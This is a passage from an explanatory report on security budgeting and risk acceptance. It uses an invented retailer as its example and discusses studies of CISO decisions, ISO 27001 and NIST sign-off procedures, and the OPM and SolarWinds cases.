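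Despite the slogan "Stop doing risk", Shostack still sees a role for risk management in dealing with threats that have no easy fix (Shostack + Friends, *Risk Management and Threat Modeling*). The retailer doesn't need a simulation to decide to update its outdated server. Deciding whether to keep storing card numbers is harder, because storing them brings in sales every day but might one day cost millions.

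### Ranking options with rough figures

An analyst can often rank two purchases without knowing the expected loss. Suppose that, for the same price, the retailer can buy a login system that would prevent 35% to 60% of incidents or a backup system that would cut the cost of each incident by 10% to 30%. The login system is better whether the expected loss is $450,000 or $830,000, because it would reduce that loss by at least 35% and the backup system would reduce it by at most 30%. TaoSecurity's *More Thoughts on FAIR* (2007), an early criticism of FAIR, called its results a "feel-good exercise" when no real evidence supports them, but defended using the basic risk equation in this way, to show what happens when one factor changes and the others stay the same.

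Ranking purchases still requires an estimate of what each would achieve. The 35% to 60% has to be the fall in all incidents, not just in those that begin with a stolen password, because attackers can switch routes, as Parker points out.

Rough figures are much less useful for deciding how much to spend in total. Suppose the login system costs $300,000 a year and would halve the number of incidents. It would save about $415,000 a year if the expected loss is $830,000, but only about $225,000 if the analysts cap losses at $100 million. The retailer should buy it only in the first case.

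When two security measures rank closely, their order can depend on the tail as well. If the expected loss is finite, halving the number of incidents reduces it by the same amount as halving the cost of each. But a board may care more about the chance of a single loss above $10 million. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, halving the number of incidents halves that chance. Halving the cost of each incident cuts it by 56% if α is 1.2, but by only 38% if α is 0.7.

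The FAIR Institute argues that calibrated ranges and simulation will always improve on ratings such as "high" or "medium", which depend on the same guesses without stating them. Stating a guess makes it possible to check, but the claim that ranges and simulation are always better needs evidence. ISACA's *Why Cyber Insurance Needs Probabilistic and Statistical Cyberrisk Assessments More Than Ever* calls for measuring how well assessment methods work, and Shostack also wants researchers to study the methods' accuracy and cost.

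Few executives set budgets from such figures, but the retailer could still test how well its analysts estimate. They could write down 90% ranges for common problems, such as the number of lost laptops, hours of downtime or staff who fall for a test email, and count a year later how many results fall inside them. If only half do, the board should expect the analysts' range for a $10 million breach to be too narrow as well. If nine in ten do, the analysts have shown that they estimate common events well, but this is weaker evidence that they can estimate rare ones.

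## How budgets are set in practice

Security managers usually start from last year's budget. They rarely calculate one from the probability and cost of a breach. The CISO adds a list of missing controls and some evidence of what other firms spend, and the finance chief decides how much of the request the firm can afford.

### The retailer's budget round

Suppose the retailer has sales of $200 million a year and last year spent $7.8 million on IT, including $1 million on security. The CISO starts from the $1 million because the firm has already committed most of it. The *2025 Security Budget Summary Report*, a survey of 587 CISOs by the research firm IANS and the recruiters Artico Search, found that staff took up 39% of the average security budget, software 29% and outside services 12%. The retailer could not stop paying for these without dismissing people or switching off controls.

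Next, the CISO compares the firm's controls with a framework, which is a list of what a security programme should cover. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has headings such as identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under each heading, the team records what the firm has and what it wants, then puts the differences in a gap list. The retailer's list contains a new login system for $300,000 a year, better backups for $300,000, and staff to watch for intruders at night for $200,000.

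The CISO also looks up what similar firms spend. IANS advertises its figures for this purpose, and *The Latest Security Budget Trends & Benchmarks* offers data to help CISOs "justify budget and headcount requests".

Meanwhile, the finance chief has looked at the sales forecast and told every department that its budget can grow by at most 5%, which is $50,000 for security. The CISO asks for $800,000 and describes a competitor's recent breach. The finance chief answers that sales are weak and doubts the team could hire night staff this year anyway. The CISO gets the $50,000, buys the login system for the firm's administrators only, and leaves the rest of the list for next year.

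Nobody in this round has asked how much risk the firm will tolerate. If the power curve used earlier describes the retailer, its best new spending is $432,000, and spending $50,000 leaves a 16% yearly chance of a serious breach. A board with a 10% risk budget would be well over it without having discussed it. When IANS released its 2025 figures, Steve Martano of Artico Search described the same problem as "a growing gap between the company's risk appetite and operational security". His firm recruits security staff, so it has an interest in larger budgets, but the gap arises whenever a firm sets its risk appetite and its budget in separate meetings.

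### Interviews with 40 security executives

The most detailed account of these decisions, *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (Moore, Dynes and Chang, 2015), is more than a decade old. It draws on interviews with 40 executives, nearly all of them CISOs and most at large organisations in finance, retail, health care and government. IBM paid for the study and found most of the participants, so they may not be typical.

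The researchers asked each executive to name the three strongest reasons for their security spending. The most common answers by far were perceived risk reduction and compliance, which means meeting written requirements set by a law, a standard or a customer. Only one executive chose cost reduction. Few of the executives had measured how much their purchases actually reduced risk. To decide which threats to tackle first, they relied most on industry best practice and frameworks, then on past attacks on their own firm. "Gut" and "what peers are doing" ranked last.

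Only a few of the CISOs used return on investment, which compares the money a purchase saves with the money it costs. A health care CISO called it "a fallacy" in security because his department was a cost to the business. Another didn't want to tell his board that there was a 20% chance of a $20 million breach in the next five years, because he thought such arguments did not persuade executives. Some financial firms still required the calculation, but their CISOs had the impression that the boards did not base their decisions on it.

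The exceptions were cases where somebody could calculate the savings. One financial CISO tested a code review programme for nine months and concluded that catching errors early saved his organisation $1–2 million. A retail CISO estimated that losing his firm's card records could bring a $2 million fine plus the cost of repairs. The firm held about ten times as many records of other personal information, so he prioritised protecting those. He did not attempt the same calculation for encryption.

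Moore and colleagues also found that 46% of interviewees thought their own organisation was spending about the right amount, but only 7% thought the same of their peers. Another 64% thought their peers spent too little, and 29% volunteered that peers spent money in the wrong areas. The 46% and 7% could both be accurate, although the gap looks like overconfidence. If about half of all firms underspend, a CISO whose own budget is adequate can still say that other firms, taken together, spend too little. This explanation fits the 29% less well, since a CISO seldom knows in detail what other firms buy.

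Money was not the main constraint in 2015. Budgets had risen for 88% of those interviewed, and one CISO, whose budget had nearly doubled, said he had never seen a request turned down. When senior managers did resist, it was often because they doubted the security team could hire enough people to carry out its plans. Government was the exception, where one US federal CISO said that if he spotted a threat in 2014, he had to put the response in his purchasing plan for 2017.

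### Budget growth in 2025 and 2026

Average growth in security budgets fell from 17% in 2022 to 8% in 2024 and 4% in 2025, according to IANS. In 2026 the average was 5%, according to Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, but the median was zero. Hinton (2026), in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*, reports that 45% of CISOs in the 2026 survey had flat budgets and another 10% had cuts, so the average came from large increases at a minority of firms. The typical firm therefore did not increase its spending in a year when, in AISI's tests, a new model cut the cost of an attack by 60%.

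Who owns an organisation appears to affect its security budget more than news of attacks does. Budgets grew by an average of 14% at companies backed by venture capital and 1% at government bodies and nonprofits. Among CISOs whose budgets grew, 48% gave increased risk as a reason, but only 3% mentioned a major breach in their industry. Among those whose budgets shrank, 78% blamed cost-cutting across the whole company. Firms may still be responding to risk, because venture-backed companies often grow quickly and have more to protect each year. But the IANS report, quoted in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026), names ownership and financial performance as the two factors that matter most.

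AI was the most popular use for new money in 2026, chosen by 69% of CISOs. They could choose several priorities, so not all of them necessarily put AI first. The category includes both tools that automate a security team's work and protection for the firm's own AI systems. Software rose from 29% of the average security budget to 35% in a year, nearly level with staff. A firm with a flat budget has to cut something else to buy AI.

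ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* found average growth of 5%, but the consultancy BCG surveyed about 300 security leaders and found that spending grew by 12% in 2025, three times the IANS figure. More than 80% of BCG's respondents expected to keep increasing their budgets into 2027. BCG may have surveyed larger firms, but that might not explain the gap, because IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) found that growth had also slowed at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. A CISO who wants to show the board that other companies are spending more can choose a survey that supports the claim.

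### What a peer ratio can justify

CISOs often compare security budgets as a share of IT spending or revenue, which allows comparisons between firms of different sizes. In its 2025 survey, IANS found that security averaged 10.9% of IT spending and 0.69% of revenue. The Retail & Hospitality Information Sharing and Analysis Center (RH-ISAC) found averages of 5.8% and 0.75% in its own survey of CISOs, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*.

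The two surveys nearly agree about revenue but differ by almost a factor of two about IT spending. Applied to the retailer, they give these budgets:

| Peer average | Security budget for the retailer |
|---|---|
| 5.8% of IT spending (retail and hospitality) | $452,000 |
| 10.9% of IT spending (all industries) | $850,000 |
| 0.69% of revenue (all industries) | $1,380,000 |
| 0.75% of revenue (retail and hospitality) | $1,500,000 |

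The retailer spends $1 million on cybersecurity. The CISO can accurately quote the surveys' revenue figures to argue that this is at least $380,000 less than its peers spend, while the finance chief can accurately quote the IT figures to argue that it is at least $150,000 more.

An average of ratios may not describe any actual firm. RH-ISAC's respondents spent an average of 3.9% of revenue on IT, 5.8% of their IT budget on security, and 0.75% of revenue on security. But a firm that matched the first two averages would spend only about 0.23% of its revenue on security, less than a third of the reported 0.75%. The three averages can all be right if a few firms spend unusually heavily on both IT and security, or if different firms answered each question. The average share of revenue spent on security also rose from 0.57% to 0.75% in a single year, although Help Net Security describes budgets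 that grow in small steps. This suggests that the mix of respondents changed more than firms' spending did.

Security's share of IT spending can also change when security itself has not. IANS found that the average share fell from 11.9% to 10.9% between 2024 and 2025, although the average security budget grew. It attributes the fall to faster growth in spending on AI and cloud services. If the retailer moved its website to a more expensive cloud provider, security's share would fall and the CISO could claim to be falling behind, even though the retailer's defences had not changed.

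Larger companies also tend to spend a smaller share of revenue on security. IANS puts typical budgets at about $1 million for companies with revenue of up to $100 million, and at more than $30 million for those above $10 billion, or about 1% and 0.3% of revenue at those thresholds. A $200 million retailer should therefore compare itself with retailers of about its own size, if it can find enough of them.

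A peer ratio is still useful for spotting an extreme case. If the retailer spent only $100,000, it would be far below all four figures in the table, and the board should ask why. There might be a good reason, such as the retailer having handed all its card data to a specialist firm. But no ratio can show that $1 million is enough, because the average firm may be spending the wrong amount. Most of the CISOs Moore and colleagues interviewed believed their peers were underspending, so a CISO who uses the peer average as a target may be asking to match firms that other CISOs consider underfunded.

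Copying other firms can also hide how little anybody knows. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) cites a Finnish study in which security managers chose products by following other firms. Following them is sensible only if some of those firms have tested the products.

### Purchases after a ransomware attack

Hajizada and colleagues studied how firms change what they buy after an attack. They paired each of 102 US organisations that had disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with one in the same line of business that had a similar number of employees and no known attack. They used a commercial database to identify the security products each organisation used in 2018 and in 2022, then compared how much the two groups had changed. This comparison removes the effect of trends that affected all firms equally.

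In 2018 both groups had products for about 1.5 of the five functions in NIST's framework. By 2022 the attacked organisations covered 2.42 functions and the others 1.93. The difference was clearer in the four areas that the researchers considered most important: firewalls, control over who can log in, protection for individual computers, and systems that collect and analyse security alerts. The attacked organisations went from covering 1.31 of these areas to 1.91, while the others stayed at about 1.4. The attacked group's total number of products also rose faster, but that difference was not statistically significant.

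The attacked organisations also turned to the biggest vendors and to "platform" vendors, which sell several kinds of security product. Hajizada and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these vendors' products are better, only that attacked firms seem to believe so. Even that may overstate the change. The attacked group used fewer platform products on average than the other group in 2018 (0.76 against 1.04) and had only caught up by 2022 (7.31 against 7.25). The study's statistical method also counts a move from no products to one as a much larger change than a move from one to seven.

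An attack can be a good reason to spend more, because it reveals a working route into the firm's systems. But a single breach would not prove that the retailer's estimate of a 20% yearly chance was too low, so it does not always justify a bigger budget. The attacked organisations may have discovered real gaps, or been frightened into buying more than the risk justified. Insurers or customers may also have insisted on new controls. The data show which products firms installed, but not why they installed them or how much they spent.

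A breach at another firm may have a weaker and shorter-lived effect on a budget than a breach at the firm itself. In 2015 most of Moore's interviewees attributed their managers' support to recent breaches in the news, especially the one at the health insurer Anthem. In the 2026 IANS survey, very few CISOs gave a breach in their industry as a reason for a larger budget, although breaches were common.

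### The CISO as soothsayer

The finance chief and the board usually cannot check the CISO's requests for themselves. Da Silva and Jensen (2022), in *Cyber security is a dark art*, interviewed 15 CISOs and six senior leaders at 18 companies, mostly multinationals based in the United Kingdom. Without intending an insult, they compare the CISO to a soothsayer, who interprets signs that nobody else can and advises rulers on what to do.

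The interviews suggest how firms choose a level of security without calculating it. One finance chief said that his company did not "gold-plate" its security but did not short-change it either. A CISO described asking the board whether it wanted "good practice" or "best practice". That question gives the board no probability, loss or price with which to judge its risk appetite, and the CISO decides what counts as good. Another CISO said that he relied on "judgement and gut feeling" where he had no data. Executives had put "gut" near the bottom of Moore's list, but he may have been more candid than they were, or gut feeling may be easier to admit in conversation than on a form.

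Several CISOs put their requests in financial terms because those were the only terms they shared with the board. Others used fear. One ran simulated attacks for the executive committee and described watching its members panic. Another said that after giving managers a frightening account, he explained what his team was doing about it to reassure them somewhat. Such exercises can teach managers useful things, but how frightened they feel depends on the scenario the CISO chose, regardless of how likely it is.

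Da Silva and Jensen use the term "cyber sophistry" for advice that serves the adviser's own interests. A CISO who expects to lose the job after a serious breach has a reason to ask for more protection than the business needs, and a growing threat makes the CISO harder to replace. One CISO admitted that misleading the board would be "very easy" because its members did not know enough. The study can't show how often this happens. The interviewer was himself a CISO, and the researchers found most participants through their own contacts.

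They propose that firms treat the CISO more like a weather forecaster, as someone who advises on the level of risk but does not promise to prevent harm. They also suggest having another senior person with security expertise, perhaps a non-executive director, who can challenge the CISO's assessment. The second suggestion is easier to put into practice, because a CISO who forecasts a 10% yearly chance of a serious breach may never find out whether the forecast was right, whereas weather forecasters find out the next day.

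### Experiments with budget decisions

If experience made people better at these decisions, a board would have good reason to trust the CISO's judgement even without figures. Two groups of researchers have used games to test whether it does.

Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues (2021), in *The best laid plans or lack thereof*, studied 208 teams (948 players) that had to protect a small hydroelectric company in a game. Each team received $100,000 of game money in each of four rounds and chose from a list of defences that included firewalls, staff training and security cameras. After every round, a game master told the team which attacks had succeeded. About 30% of the teams went bankrupt.

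No profession did significantly better than the others. Teams of only security specialists went bankrupt 20% of the time, but there were just 35 such teams, so the gap between 20% and 30% could easily be due to chance. The result is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help. Mixing professions made no significant difference either.

The researchers also transcribed the discussions of eight teams of security specialists. Most bought firewalls early, with little discussion of what a firewall would protect. "But you've got to have a Firewall, haven't you?" one player asked. Another team imagined how the boss would react if an attack came after they had bought assessments instead of firewalls. That worry is sensible for the employee, even if the assessments would have been better for the company.

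Only one of the eight teams worked systematically through the threats, and it went bankrupt after concentrating too much on one weakness in its databases. Many teams bought cameras straight after a break-in at the power plant, which addressed that problem but used up money they needed elsewhere. One team dismissed the break-in and later suffered a data breach through a device the intruder had left behind.

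The game's designers chose the attacks in advance, and that choice determined which decisions counted as good. Teams without a firewall suffered early on, so buying one out of habit was the right move. The same habit might fail in a real firm with unusual systems, and the game couldn't show that.

*Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, 2017) reports an experiment on whether people invest early enough. Thirty-eight professionals with an average of 15 years' experience and 29 students with none managed a simulated company over repeated runs of five simulated years. To maximise profit, they could put up to 5% of the IT budget into each of prevention, detection and response. Defences took time to build, so players who invested before the first attack earned less at the start and much more later.

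Across 1,479 runs of the simulation, the professionals' best results were not significantly better than the students', whether the attacks came at fixed or random times. Professionals who played more often had higher best scores, which Jalali interprets as learning. This is weak evidence, because a best score tends to rise with more attempts even without learning. Players could replay the five years within minutes, while the retailer's CISO makes one budget a year and in most years sees no result.

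The delay makes a yearly budget round riskier than it looks. If the retailer waits for an attack before paying for night monitoring, it remains exposed while it approves the money and hires and trains the staff.

### Why formal models stay unused

Economists have produced formulas for security spending for more than twenty years, yet Al Salek, in the outline *From Adoption to Assimilation*, describes formal models as "largely unused" in organisations. Al Salek argues that technical shortcomings alone do not explain this, and that a firm will use a model only if it fits the way the firm already makes decisions, collects data and holds people to account. This is still a hypothesis, which Al Salek proposes to test with a survey, but the interviews and experiments support parts of it.

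Lack of data is the most obvious obstacle. The retailer can't estimate the probability or cost of a serious breach from its own records, and a CISO who makes the figures up may be worse off than one who gives none. Moore and colleagues say that older return-on-investment calculations required people to fudge numbers, which might have placated managers but did not help the CISO decide. On this view, dropping the calculations was a sign of growing skill. But a CISO who leaves figures out of the request still has to guess how much each control will help, and the board can no longer see the guess.

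The formula also assumes that the firm can raise the money for the best amount of new spending. But in a budget round, the finance chief has a fixed sum to divide among departments and wants to know whether security needs the next $50,000 more than the warehouse does. The finance chief could use a model to compare the two, but only if the warehouse manager also estimated what the money would achieve.

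Accountability may be the strongest obstacle. Suppose the CISO recommends the formula's $432,000 and the board agrees. The retailer still has a 6.3% chance of a serious breach each year, and if one happens, the CISO has signed a recommendation to accept that risk. As the player who worried about having no firewalls understood, a CISO who followed a well-known framework and spent as much as other firms can say that the retailer did what everybody does.

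A firm can reduce that fear by having the manager who benefits from the risk accept it in writing, so that the CISO's estimate is treated as advice rather than a promise. It can also start with purchases whose effects it can count, as the financial CISO did with code reviews, before using a model to set the entire budget.

### Frameworks as a shared language

Frameworks are useful because they let people who know little about security take part in the decision. A retail CISO told Moore and colleagues that a framework helped him explain how the level of risk would change, what the change would cost and what should come first. Without one, he would have had to ask for products that all sounded the same to senior managers. Another CISO used a framework to report progress each year, which showed managers what they had paid for.

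All ten firms in the study that thought they were spending the right amount used a framework, compared with eight of the 12 that thought they were spending too little. With so few firms, the difference could be due to chance. Frameworks might also make CISOs more confident without making their firms safer. Moore and colleagues noticed that the CISOs trusted their frameworks while major breaches continued, and suspected that the CISOs had focused too much on whether controls were in place and too little on results.

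A framework can also become a box-ticking exercise. One CISO mainly aimed to score well against it and keep audit findings low. At another firm, the security team often skipped the ten highest risks in its own framework and worked on the eleventh because it believed that one mattered most. Its CISO eventually wondered why they were putting so much effort into a ranking they did not follow.

Those failures come from using a list of controls to rank them by value, which requires information the list doesn't contain. The retailer could keep its gap list and add two columns, one for each item's yearly cost and one for a rough range of what it would achieve. The CISO already has ranges for the login system and the backups but would have to produce one for the night staff. The finance chief could challenge all three. The board would then see roughly how much risk it was leaving in place with each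 item it did not fund.

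## Risk acceptance and sign-off on residual risk

After the budget round, the retailer still has weaknesses it did not pay to fix. Under a formal acceptance procedure, a named manager signs to accept each one until a set date.

### One server, from scan to signature

Suppose the retailer's online orders pass through an old server. The monthly vulnerability scan, which checks every machine for known weaknesses, flags this one because its maker has stopped issuing security updates. An intruder who took over the server could reach the card database. The security team puts the yearly chance of that at 4% and rates the finding "high". The retailer's policy gives the team that runs a machine 30 days to fix a high finding or request an exception.

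The order software runs only on this server, and replacing both would cost $300,000, which the online sales department does not have this year. Its staff therefore request an exception. They explain why they can't meet the deadline, how long they need and what they will do in the meantime, which is called the compensating control. In this case, the engineers change the firewall so that only two other machines can connect to the old server. The security team estimates that this halves the yearly chance of a breach to 2%, which is the residual risk that somebody has to accept.

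The head of online sales is the risk owner and signs the form. The CISO supplies the estimate and may object, but does not make the decision. The retailer also limits what each manager can accept. A department head can sign for up to $250,000 of expected loss a year and the finance chief for up to $1 million, and only the board can accept more. A 2% chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $200,000 a year, so the head of online sales can sign alone. (These limits, like the retailer's other figures, are invented.)

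The form expires after 12 months, and the 30-day deadline then applies again unless the owner renews the exception. A careful renewal repeats most of the original work. Somebody tests whether the firewall still blocks other machines, because an engineer may have opened it for a new supplier. Somebody else checks for new ways to attack the server and asks what became of the plan to replace it. A year without a breach is weak evidence that the risk is low, so it does not justify renewal.

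### Two formal versions

ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), known as ISO 27001, is the international standard for managing information security. Clause 6.1.3 requires a firm to decide how to respond to its risks, write a treatment plan, and get the risk owners to approve the plan and accept the residual risks. High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Clause 6.1.3 Information Security Risk Treatment*, a guide from a company that sells templates for the standard, describes how firms usually document this. Once the new controls are working, the firm assesses the risk again, records what remains in its risk register and notes the owners' acceptance in the minutes of its next management review.

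The firm sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. An auditor can therefore check that the head of online sales accepted the 2% risk, but cannot use the standard to judge whether 2% is too high. The standard also requires firms to reassess their risks at planned intervals, but does not set the length of those intervals.

The US government's equivalent is the authorisation to operate, which covers a whole computer system instead of a single weakness. Butler and Douglas, in a guide for software teams that work for federal agencies, define it as a senior official's decision to let a system run and to explicitly accept the resulting risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation. The retailer's form includes only the retailer's own potential losses from a breach.

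NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), published as Special Publication 800-37, sets out the steps for authorising a system. An agency first classifies the system by how much harm its failure could do, then selects and installs controls. An assessor tests the controls and reports what does not work. An authorising official then receives the security plan, the assessor's findings, and a plan of action that lists known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can authorise the system, authorise it with conditions, or refuse. Others can prepare the decision, but the official cannot delegate the decision itself.

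Agencies long had to repeat this process every three years. The White House budget office now also lets them make these decisions continuously, using constant monitoring, if that monitoring is good enough.

A federal system is supposed to stop running if nobody signs its authorisation, but the retailer's server keeps running after its form expires, and the only consequence is an overdue item on the security team's list.

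### What five years of acceptance cost

The form given to the head of online sales compares one year's expected loss, $200,000, with the full $300,000 price of a new server that would last several years. This makes signing look cheaper than buying the server. If the server lasted five years and removed nearly all of the risk, it would cost $60,000 a year and prevent nearly $200,000 a year in expected losses.

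The form shows the same misleading comparison every year, so a manager who signs the first time has the same reason to sign again. After the original acceptance and four renewals, the retailer still has the old server and has carried $1 million of expected loss to avoid spending $300,000. The chance of at least one breach over the five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

The retailer should still accept the risk if it already plans to close the old order system in a year, because the expected loss takes 18 months to exceed the price of the replacement. It might also wait if the server could become unnecessary for some other reason. Ignoring interest, a year's delay costs $200,000 in expected loss and saves $300,000 only if the retailer never has to buy the replacement, so the chance of that would have to be above two-thirds to justify waiting.

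A better form would require a realistic estimate of how long the weakness will last and the expected loss for that whole period. The retailer could also apply its signing limits to the running total. The first renewal would bring the total to $400,000, above a department head's $250,000 limit, so the request would go to the finance chief. Unlike the head of online sales, the finance chief could approve the $300,000 purchase.

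### Eleven small risks

The server is unlikely to be the retailer's only exception. The table shows what happens if the retailer accepts several weaknesses at once, each with an independent 2% yearly chance of causing the $10 million breach.

| Accepted weaknesses | Yearly chance of at least one breach | Combined expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $200,000 |
| 5 | 9.6% | $1,000,000 |
| 6 | 11.4% | $1,200,000 |
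| 11 | 19.9% | $2,200,000 |
| 20 | 33.2% | $4,000,000 |

Eleven such weaknesses would account for the retailer's entire 20% yearly chance of a serious breach. No manager would have broken a rule, because each signed for $200,000, which is below the limit. If the board had set a risk budget of 10% a year, the sixth signature would have taken the total over it without anyone on the board seeing the form.

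The figures assume that the weaknesses are independent, and real ones often overlap. If an intruder would need the same stolen password to exploit any of the eleven, the chance of a breach could be much closer to 2% than to 20%. Weaknesses can also make each other worse. One flaw might let an intruder into a machine that holds nothing valuable, while another leaves an administrator's password on that machine. Each owner could honestly call their own flaw minor, even though the two together give the intruder access to the card database. Somebody therefore has to read the forms together, and a procedure that handles one request at a time does not require that.

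The board could treat the total as a budget, much as Google does with its error budgets. Five accepted weaknesses of 2% each would nearly use up a 10% allowance, even if the retailer had no other risks. Anyone wanting a sixth exception would have to get one of the five fixed or ask the board for a larger allowance. This would give managers a reason to look for the cheapest repair, which might be in another department.

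Such a budget gives managers an incentive to shrink their estimates. If they wrote 1% on each form instead of 2%, ten weaknesses would fit where five did before. The retailer should therefore not let the person who wants the exception choose the estimate. Marcus Ranum, then chief security officer of the security company Tenable, quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on a similar problem at NASA, where working engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while some estimates from management were as low as 1 in 100,000. A limit on the number and age of open exceptions is cruder than a limit on their combined risk, but managers can't meet it by lowering their estimates.

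### Systems that ran without a signature

Most public detail about how organisations handle accepted risks comes from audits and court filings, which concentrate on failures. One of the best-documented cases is the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees and, in 2015, also ran background investigations for security clearances. That year it disclosed that attackers had stolen sensitive personal information about millions of people.

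The agency's inspector general, an independent watchdog within it, had issued a warning the previous November. According to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014), 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation that year missed the deadline but were still running. OPM had 47 major systems in total. Two of the 11 were support systems that hosted more than 65% of all the systems OPM operated itself. Two others belonged to the office in charge of background investigations, and one to the inspector general's own office.

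The auditors attributed the delays to offices that started the process too late, did not budget for the contractors they needed, or ignored the agency's templates. Nothing happened to the owners of systems that missed the deadline. The auditors recommended judging system owners' performance partly on whether they kept their authorisations current, and asked the director to consider shutting down systems without a current authorisation. The agency's technology office answered that it would keep authorisations current and avoid interrupting OPM's operations. In June 2015, the inspector general's head of audits confirmed to a House committee that OPM had not shut down any of the systems (Esser, 2015, *Statement of Michael R. Esser*).

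Shutting down the two support systems would have immediately stopped most of OPM's work, whereas leaving them on carried a risk that might never materialise. System owners had little reason to fear this penalty, because it would have hurt OPM so badly. A smaller penalty, such as a poor performance rating for the owner, would have been easier to impose.

In April 2015 OPM's chief information officer extended every system authorisation that had expired and every one due to expire by September 2016. The agency was moving to new infrastructure and would have to authorise each system again afterwards, so authorising them before the move seemed wasteful. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* (2015) found that up to 23 systems could go without a thorough assessment as a result. The auditors expected the move to take at least five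 years, long enough for nearly two rounds of authorisation.

The technology office called the extension a "risk-based cost-effective decision". The auditors replied that it could not have been based on risk, because nobody had assessed the risks. They accepted that the director might still decide to keep the systems running, but wanted a formal record of that decision. OPM had also failed to document the weaknesses it was accepting on its servers and databases, a gap the auditors had first reported in 2011. In both the 2014 and 2015 audits, most systems had planned repairs that were more than 120 days overdue.

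The auditors argued that the authorisation assessment almost always finds significant problems, and that OPM could not fix problems it had not found. They did not consider a system insecure merely because it had no authorisation, or claim that valid authorisations would have stopped the attackers. They described the attack as advanced and wrote that it "may have been impossible to prevent", even on a much better network.

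OPM, which had been accepting risks without signatures, later hurried to clear the backlog in what it called a sprint. According to GovConWire's *2 years after massive data breach OPM still has IT vulnerabilities* (2017), the inspector general found that the assessors did not have enough accurate and complete information to make valid decisions about risk. The agency was therefore signing for risks it had not properly examined.

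### The form in the SolarWinds case

SolarWinds sells network management software to companies and government agencies. Its main product, Orion, brought in 45% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2020. That year, attackers who had broken into the company's systems hid malicious code in Orion, and nearly 18,000 customers received the altered software. The attackers used it for further attacks on about 100 of them.

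In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. The SEC's press release, *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown*, quoted an internal document from September 2020 that described more security problems than the company's engineers could fix. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) identified the document as a Risk Acceptance Form.

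According to the SEC, SolarWinds used these forms for risks that fell outside its standard guidelines. Brown was one of a few people who could approve them, and usually one of the two who did. An engineering manager sent the September form to Brown and others, asking them to accept "the risk of legacy issues in the Orion Platform". The manager's reason was that the problems found over the previous month had "outstripped the capacity of Engineering teams to resolve". The SEC did not say in that passage whether anyone approved the request.

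The risk acceptance form went to Brown, the head of security, for a decision, rather than to an executive responsible for Orion's sales. The form also covered a whole category of problems, so nobody could attach a probability, a cost or a compensating control to it. The engineers were asking for acceptance because they could not keep up with the problems, so Brown had little to decide unless somebody could hire more engineers or delay other work. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds appeared to have no process for deciding when a product had too many flaws to keep distributing. Google's error budget does include a stopping rule of this kind.

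Refusing the form would not have prevented the attack. By September 2020 the attackers had been inside the company's network for at least 20 months, and they had begun adding malicious code to Orion in February. The earlier opportunity was to close a gap in the company's remote access system, which let people connect from devices that SolarWinds did not manage. The SEC alleged that a network engineer identified the gap in June 2018, that the company did not close it, and that the attackers came in through it in January 2019. It also argued that too many accounts had administrator rights, which made the gap more serious by helping the attackers once they were inside.

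The SEC's case was that SolarWinds and Brown told investors and customers one thing about security while their internal documents described another, not that they had accepted too much risk. In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let the SEC pursue those about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) announced on 20 November 2025 that the agency was dropping the case with prejudice, which means it cannot bring the same claims again. The agency described this as a use of its discretion that did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Because the case never went to trial, the allegations about the form remain unproven.

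### When a signature carries personal liability

Brown's case worried security chiefs because the SEC had sued him personally. He had approved risk acceptance forms and signed internal certifications about the company's security controls, and senior executives relied on those certifications when they signed the company's public filings. Other regulators have written the signer's role into their rules.

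New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms in the state, requires each firm to file a statement every April, signed by its highest-ranking executive and its CISO. The signers either certify that the firm materially complied with the department's cybersecurity regulation during the previous year, or acknowledge that it did not, identify the requirements it missed and explain when it will meet them. The regulation sets no separate fine for the signers, but both are named on the certificate if it proves false.

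The regulation also contains its own exception procedure. A firm that cannot use multi-factor login where it is required may use compensating controls that are at least as secure, provided that the CISO approves them in writing and reviews them at least once a year. ISO 27001 instead gives sign-off to the risk owner. Having the CISO approve these exceptions makes some sense because the CISO is making a technical judgement about whether one control is as good as another, not a business decision about whether to tolerate a higher risk to save money.

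The European Union's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, makes top management responsible for cybersecurity at organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Management bodies must approve their organisation's security measures, oversee them and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold these managers liable if the organisation breaks the directive's security requirements, though national laws determine how far that liability goes in practice. At the most important organisations, if other enforcement fails, the authorities can also seek to ban a chief executive temporarily from managing the business.

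Liability could change what managers sign if the personal loss were large enough. Suppose the head of online sales would lose a $20,000 bonus by paying for the new server, and would lose a job worth $200,000 if attackers got in through the old one. With a 2% chance of a breach, signing the acceptance has an expected personal cost of $4,000, so the manager is better off signing, even though accepting the risk for five years would cost the retailer far more than the server. The manager would prefer to buy the replacement only if the personal loss exceeded $1 million.

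A very large penalty makes the manager too cautious. If a breach would cost them $5 million personally, they would accept at most a 0.4% annual risk of a breach to protect the same bonus. They would then buy the $300,000 server even if the retailer planned to close the order system in a few months.

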